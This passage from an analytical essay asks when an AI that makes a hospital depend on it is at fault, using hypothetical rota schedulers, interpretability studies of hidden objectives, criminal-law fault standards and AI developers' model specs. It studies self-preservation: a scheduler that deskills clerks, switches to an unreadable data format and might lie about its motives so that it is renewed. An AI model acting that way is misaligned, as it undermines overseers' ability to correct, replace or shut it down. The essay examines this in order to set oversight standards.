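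The researchers could turn this activity into a correct English description of the coming step about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and more than 90% of the time three tokens (small chunks of text) before the step began. When they then copied the activity into an unfinished program in another language, the model carried out at least part of the same operation, in different code, in up to 96% of cases. That is much better evidence of a goal than a description alone, because it shows that the activity guides what the model does.

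The method would still have trouble telling the two schedulers apart. Its main tests identify what a model is about to do, and both schedulers are about to move the rota data into a new format, but for different reasons. The prompt in the coding tasks also listed every step, and Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model keeps rereading the list instead of carrying the goal forward. The hospital's instructions would not include a wish to stay on for the model to reread. The researchers do report that their readings were informative about a misaligned model's intentions, so the approach may extend beyond listed steps.

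Other tools have found motives that researchers planted. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. The researchers found internal features associated with each objective, and suppressing these features stopped the behaviour completely. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words, using models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The tool named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. The text contained the hints but never the word, which only partly answers the standard objection that such tools may simply rework the surrounding text.

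The results are less encouraging for behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. One model misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 answers when the code used the names "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers changed these to "a" and "b". They then tested whether any of three tools for reading a model's internals helped another AI predict which edits would change a behaviour, and none did.

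The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but one of them explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. Similarly, the time-saving scheduler may well predict that the clerks will lose their skills and that the hospital will then renew, but a tool that found both predictions would have found only a foreseen side effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) notes that being able to decode information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether the scheduler uses its prediction of renewal, investigators would have to suppress that prediction and see whether the scheduler started sharing cases. This would be the guarantee test carried out inside the model.

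Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict how edits would change their behaviour, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of cases. A scheduler with this training could answer "Would you have trained the clerks if your renewal had been certain?" But a scheduler that wanted to be renewed would have a reason to answer falsely, so the administrators would need to check some of its answers by experiment.

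### How disapproval affects the verdict

The harm from dependence can influence how people interpret evidence about why an AI is creating it. Knobe measured this effect in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. Of the people who read this version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. A second experiment, with 42 people, used a story about an officer whose order affects soldiers' safety. When the order put soldiers in danger, 77% said that he did so intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them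 out of danger.

The chairman closely resembles the time-saving scheduler, which foresees that the clerks will lose their skills but isn't influenced by it. If the results carry over, most people who learn what happened will say that the scheduler deskilled the clerks intentionally, even if they have perfect evidence that it wanted only to save time. They may not be wrong, since Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of the ordinary idea of doing something intentionally, and Bratman had already argued that people can do intentionally what they don't intend. But their answer isn't evidence that the scheduler wanted to stay in use, so it gives no reason to expect the scheduler to resist when someone offers to retrain the clerks.

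Some of the judges may be language models. Google DeepMind used one to classify Gemini's reasoning, and Karvonen and colleagues used them to review explanations. Models that learned from human writing may have picked up the same habit. Investigators can check any judge, human or AI, with a reversed version of the scenario, in which a scheduler passes awkward cases to the clerks only to save time and the clerks' skills improve as a result. A judge who says this scheduler didn't intentionally train the clerks, but the original one intentionally deskilled them, is responding to the harm. It would be safer to ask judges and witnesses a narrower question, such as whether the original scheduler would have kept the cases if the hospital had already renewed its contract.

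## Standards between intent and outcome

Criminal lawyers also have to judge people whose motives nobody can observe, and they hold people responsible for more than the harm those people wanted. As Ashton explains, the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, distinguishes four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Using dependence as a means corresponds to purpose. The other three levels could be used to hold an AI accountable for dependence it never sought, without blaming it for every bad outcome.

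### From negligence to purpose

The strictest of these standards resembles negligence. It forbids any dependence that a careful agent would have foreseen, whether or not the AI foresaw it. Both versions of the hospital AI fail. Version A leaves the staff untrained because training would reduce this year's output, and version B does so to win a second year of work. Version A would fail even if it had never considered the staff's skills, if a quick look at who was handling the cases would have revealed the problem. But the careful scheduler, which shares a quarter of the awkward cases, would fail too, because it can foresee that the hospital will end up slightly below its old level once the scheduler is gone.

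People are reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without a good enough reason. Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher Marcia Baron applies this idea to manipulation. In her view, it is enough that manipulators intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of any intent to manipulate. Version A would be reckless in this way if it thought there was a 30% chance of leaving the staff dependent and went ahead for a trivial gain in output. To decide whether the gain was trivial, overseers would have to weigh harm against benefit, as double effect also requires.

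A more lenient standard covers only dependence that the AI knows to be nearly certain. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and it is how they deal with the man who blows up his own plane for the insurance. English judges tell juries that they may infer an intention to kill only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Ashton turned the idea into a formula. An agent that intends one result obliquely intends a different result, its side effect, if either

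P(side effect, given the action) > *C*

or

P(side effect, given the action and the intended result) > *C*

where *C* is a threshold between 0 and 1, and the probabilities are the agent's own. The second line covers plans that will probably fail. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably live. But they are certain to die if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths.

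Unlike the definitions of direct intent, this formula doesn't include the agent's utility, so overseers can apply it by finding out what an AI predicts, without knowing its goals. However, the formula covers any near-certain side effect, however trivial. Ashton notes that under it, the bomber also obliquely intends not to go shopping. Overseers should therefore apply it only to the worsened fallback, because every helpful AI is certain to create some lost benefit.

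These standards also have to specify what counts as one action. Suppose an AI makes thirty decisions a year, each with a 10% chance of driving out the last experienced clerk. No single decision comes close to a threshold of 95%, but the chance that at least one drives her out is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. An AI that checked each decision separately would not notice that together they crossed the threshold.

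The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a different kind of standard, describing manipulation as careless influence. In his account, a manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it helps that person see good reasons for doing it. Version B plausibly fits this description because it aims to get the administrators to renew, regardless of whether they do so because its work is good or because they have no alternative. One complication is that dependence gives them a real reason to renew, whereas manipulators often obscure people's reasons. Version A falls outside the account because it isn't trying to influence anyone.

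The table applies these standards to version B and to three variants of version A that differ only in what they expect. It assumes that a rule against a lower level of fault also forbids the higher ones.

| The AI must not cause dependence that | Version A, certain of it | Version A, thinks it 30% likely | Version A, never considered it | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it should have foreseen | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
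| it knowingly risked without good reason | Fails, if the gain is too small | Fails, if the gain is too small | Passes | Fails |
| it knew to be at least 95% likely | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| came from its careless influence on people | Passes | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |
| it intended as a means | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The variant that never considered the staff's skills violates only the strictest standard. Under the others, a developer could avoid blame by building an AI that knew nothing about the people it worked with, and that AI would be worse at protecting them.

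### A standard in four parts

A rule doesn't have to use one level of fault throughout. The standards above can be combined as follows:

1. The AI does not create shutdown cost as a means of staying on.
2. It reports any dependence that it foresees.
3. It takes cheap steps to limit the worsened fallback.
4. People may knowingly accept the dependence that remains.

The self-preserving scheduler fails the first part. The time-saving scheduler passes it but fails the next two, because it didn't mention the clerks or share the awkward cases. A scheduler that habitually kept cases without foreseeing any effects would have nothing to report but would still fail the third part. The careful scheduler, which failed Carey and Everitt's caution condition, passes this standard if it tells the administrators about the remaining damage and they accept it.

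Other cases show that the first part needs better wording. The thwarted scheduler tried to deskill the clerks but failed, so the rule should include the words "does not try to create". The generous scheduler does outstanding work in order to be kept on. It deliberately makes shutting it down a greater loss, yet this seems a good way to earn a renewal. Limiting the rule to the worsened fallback would allow the generous scheduler's conduct, but also that of an AI that lobbied for a stipend its owner would lose by switching it off. A better rule would let an AI earn its place through the quality of its work, but not by making people's other benefits depend on its staying. The rule should also cover motives other than staying on, such as winning a bigger budget.

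The duty to report has to cover the total damage, because the loss from any single case is too small to notice, and administrators would soon stop reading the reports if the scheduler sent one for every case. It could instead report each time the fallback dropped by another point, which would give them eight warnings by the time the drop reached −8.

The timing of a report also matters, because version B would benefit from sending it late. Once the clerks have gone, a truthful message that the hospital can't manage without the AI discourages the administrators from switching it off. The same message in year 1, with an offer to share cases, would help them keep that option. A report should therefore come while a remedy is still available and should describe it.

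The standard has to specify how much performance the scheduler should give up to protect fallback, or at least who decides. Suppose the administrators tell the scheduler to give up at most one point of performance for every two points of fallback it protects. It would then have to share the first quarter of the awkward cases, which loses 1 point of performance and protects 7 points of fallback. It wouldn't have to share another quarter if that would lose 3 points of performance to protect the last point of fallback. The administrators should set this rate themselves and not leave it to an AI that may be overconfident in its own work.

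### Consent once the fallback has gone

The fourth part allows people to choose dependence, but they can choose it only if they know about it. Carroll and colleagues point out that people who are unaware of an influence can't consent to it. Administrators who renewed the contract every year without learning that the clerks were losing skill therefore consented to the service but not to the loss.

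Suppose instead that the scheduler explains in year 1 how well the hospital will manage by year 3, with and without it. The administrators estimate a 10% chance that they will ever seriously suspect a fault. On the earlier figures, the change is worth 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1 point to them, so they agree. In year 3, similar schedulers develop faults at other hospitals, and the administrators raise their estimate to 40%. The same trade would now be worth 2 − 10 × 0.4 = −2 points, so they would refuse it, but refusing at that stage would not bring back the clerks.

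A kidney donor can withdraw her consent at any time before the operation. Afterwards, the surgeon has done nothing wrong, because she consented, but her consent doesn't oblige her to give up the other kidney. Similarly, the administrators' agreement in year 1 clears the scheduler of blame for the damage they accepted, but it doesn't permit further damage or commit them to keeping the scheduler. If they want to rebuild their fallback, the scheduler should help, even though they once agreed to lose it.

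Agreement in year 3 is also weaker evidence of what the administrators want, because people who face −8 if they refuse will agree to almost anything better. An AI should therefore seek renewed consent while people can still refuse without serious harm, perhaps each time the fallback drops by 2 points. Each request should state the total fall since the AI arrived. Otherwise the administrators might agree to four losses that each look minor beside the one before, but add up to a loss they would have rejected if someone had proposed it all at once.

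Some people affected by the loss never agreed to it. A new administrator inherits the decision of whoever signed in year 1, and patients bear much of the harm from cancelled operations. Consent from the hospital's managers can settle whether the scheduler treated *them* fairly, but not whether everyone who depends on the hospital is adequately protected.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

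Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and still describes it as the final authority on Claude's character. Its wording on oversight leans towards intent. Anthropic asks Claude not to "actively" undermine authorised people who act as a check on AI, such as those who tell it to stop an action. The self-preserving scheduler would probably violate this, while the time-saving scheduler arguably would not, because it only worked quickly. But Anthropic also wants Claude to value people's ability to understand and correct it. An AI that valued this would have a reason to mention that the clerks were losing practice.

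The constitution mixes several standards for reliance. Claude should not try to foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest, which is a rule about what it attempts. It should also weigh users' long-term flourishing along with their immediate wishes, which concerns effects. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and this standard depends on consent, or at least on a guess about it.

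How much weight Claude gives dependence may vary with how it classifies it. Anthropic ranks safety, meaning not undermining oversight, above helpfulness, but wants Claude to weigh the two together rather than always let safety win. If the clerks' loss of skill counts as a threat to oversight, it should generally outweigh the benefit of faster rotas. If it counts only as a matter of the user's wellbeing, it is one of several considerations in deciding what is most helpful. Anthropic admits that such classifications will sometimes be unclear and leaves them to Claude's judgement. The constitution covers only general-access models, so a specialised model might follow different rules.

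OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This wording concerns effects, so a scheduler that left clerks unable to draw up a rota would fall short whatever its reasons.

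The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A new section requires models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag any sign that oversight is compromised. Supporting shutdown is more demanding than not resisting it, but the requirement doesn't settle whether an AI must keep its shutdown from becoming too disruptive. Models also must not use delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction. This would rule out version B's switch to an unreadable data format if the administrators had made clear that they ordered the training to keep the AI replaceable.

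The rule closest to the second and third parts of the combined standard is OpenAI's instruction to models to "control and communicate side effects". OpenAI has moved it from the root level, where nobody outside the company can override it, to the user level, where users can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

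A user who waives the rule may not be knowingly accepting dependence. A ward manager in a hurry, for example, might tell the scheduler to stop handing cases back without thinking about who will draw up the rotas in three years' time. If the hospital's ability to manage without the AI is at stake, the waiver should come from someone responsible for that ability.

### Who owes the care

An AI can follow a standard, but blaming it achieves little unless someone changes how it works. People must therefore also be responsible for dependence, and it makes sense to divide that responsibility according to what each party knows and can do.

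The scheduler has access to every case, so it can best choose which ones would give the clerks useful practice, and it may be the first to detect that the clerks are slowing down. Its developer chooses its objective and data formats and can compare hundreds of hospitals, so only the developer is likely to notice if hospitals with unpractised clerks renew more often. The hospital decides how much risk to accept and whom to employ, and the scheduler can't keep clerks in practice if the hospital has dismissed them all.

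Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, offer a way to sort such duties. Participants in their training course for engineers and reviewers choose from a list of measures that are organisational, technical or both. Technical measures concern a system's design, while organisational ones mainly concern how its provider manages it. A measure against unacceptable manipulation counts as both, because a provider may have to redesign a system and restrict how people use it. Protecting a hospital's fallback also takes both design and management, but the hospital, as the customer, has to do much of the managing.

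Rehearsed switch-offs show how the duties fit together. Suppose the hospital runs without its scheduler for one day a month. In year 1, it loses the scheduler's 10-point benefit on each of those days, an average loss of about a third of a point over the year. If the hospital waits until year 3 to start, it loses 20 points on each of those days, and the average loss is about two-thirds of a point. Sienicki and Sienicki note that preparations for recovery begin before a failure, and in this example starting early means a smaller loss and is safer for patients.

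The hospital has to schedule the rehearsals and keep enough clerks to staff them. The developer has to make sure the system stops cleanly and exports the rota in a form people can use. The scheduler should hand over its unfinished cases and point out any that the clerks haven't practised. If the hospital skips the rehearsals to save money, the scheduler has done its part by warning the administrators, and they are responsible for what follows.

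Responsibility should also follow authority. As Newsroom America reports, OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. A developer who turned off a scheduler's warnings would then be responsible for the damage those warnings could have prevented, as would an administrator who received the warnings and told the scheduler to stop sending them.

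### When protecting independence means withholding help

One objection to the combined standard is that it is paternalistic. When a clerk asks the scheduler to settle an awkward case and it hands the case back, she has to work through it by hand for the sake of a skill she may not want. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and an AI that limits its help in this way seems to do the opposite. Prégent and Grinbaum observe that measures to protect people often conflict with measures to respect their autonomy.

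The objection is especially strong here because the standard is meant to keep people in control, and an AI that decides for itself how independent they should be takes that decision away from them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative.

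The reply is that the AI doesn't have to refuse. The scheduler can share a quarter of the cases by default, explain why, and stop if the administrators tell it to after hearing what they would lose. OpenAI describes much the same role in its example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made.

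A default still influences people, because many will never change it. Carroll and colleagues mention that far more people register as organ donors when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in. Some critics would say that such a nudge bypasses people's judgement even if it benefits them. But the scheduler has to start with some division of cases, so inertia will favour one outcome. If it starts by sharing cases with the clerks, the administrators can reverse that with one instruction, having lost at most a point of performance in the meantime. If it starts by handling every case itself, they may not reconsider until they need the clerks, who by then can no longer do the work.

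Whether the AI should defer also depends on whose independence is at stake. A programmer who would rather have finished code than learn to write it mostly gives up a skill of her own, and an AI that insisted on teaching her would be a nuisance. A hospital that gives up its last means of working without an AI scheduler also exposes its patients to any fault in the scheduler. The AI can still leave that decision to the hospital, but it has good reason to ask someone with the authority to decide explicitly before the last scheduling clerk leaves.
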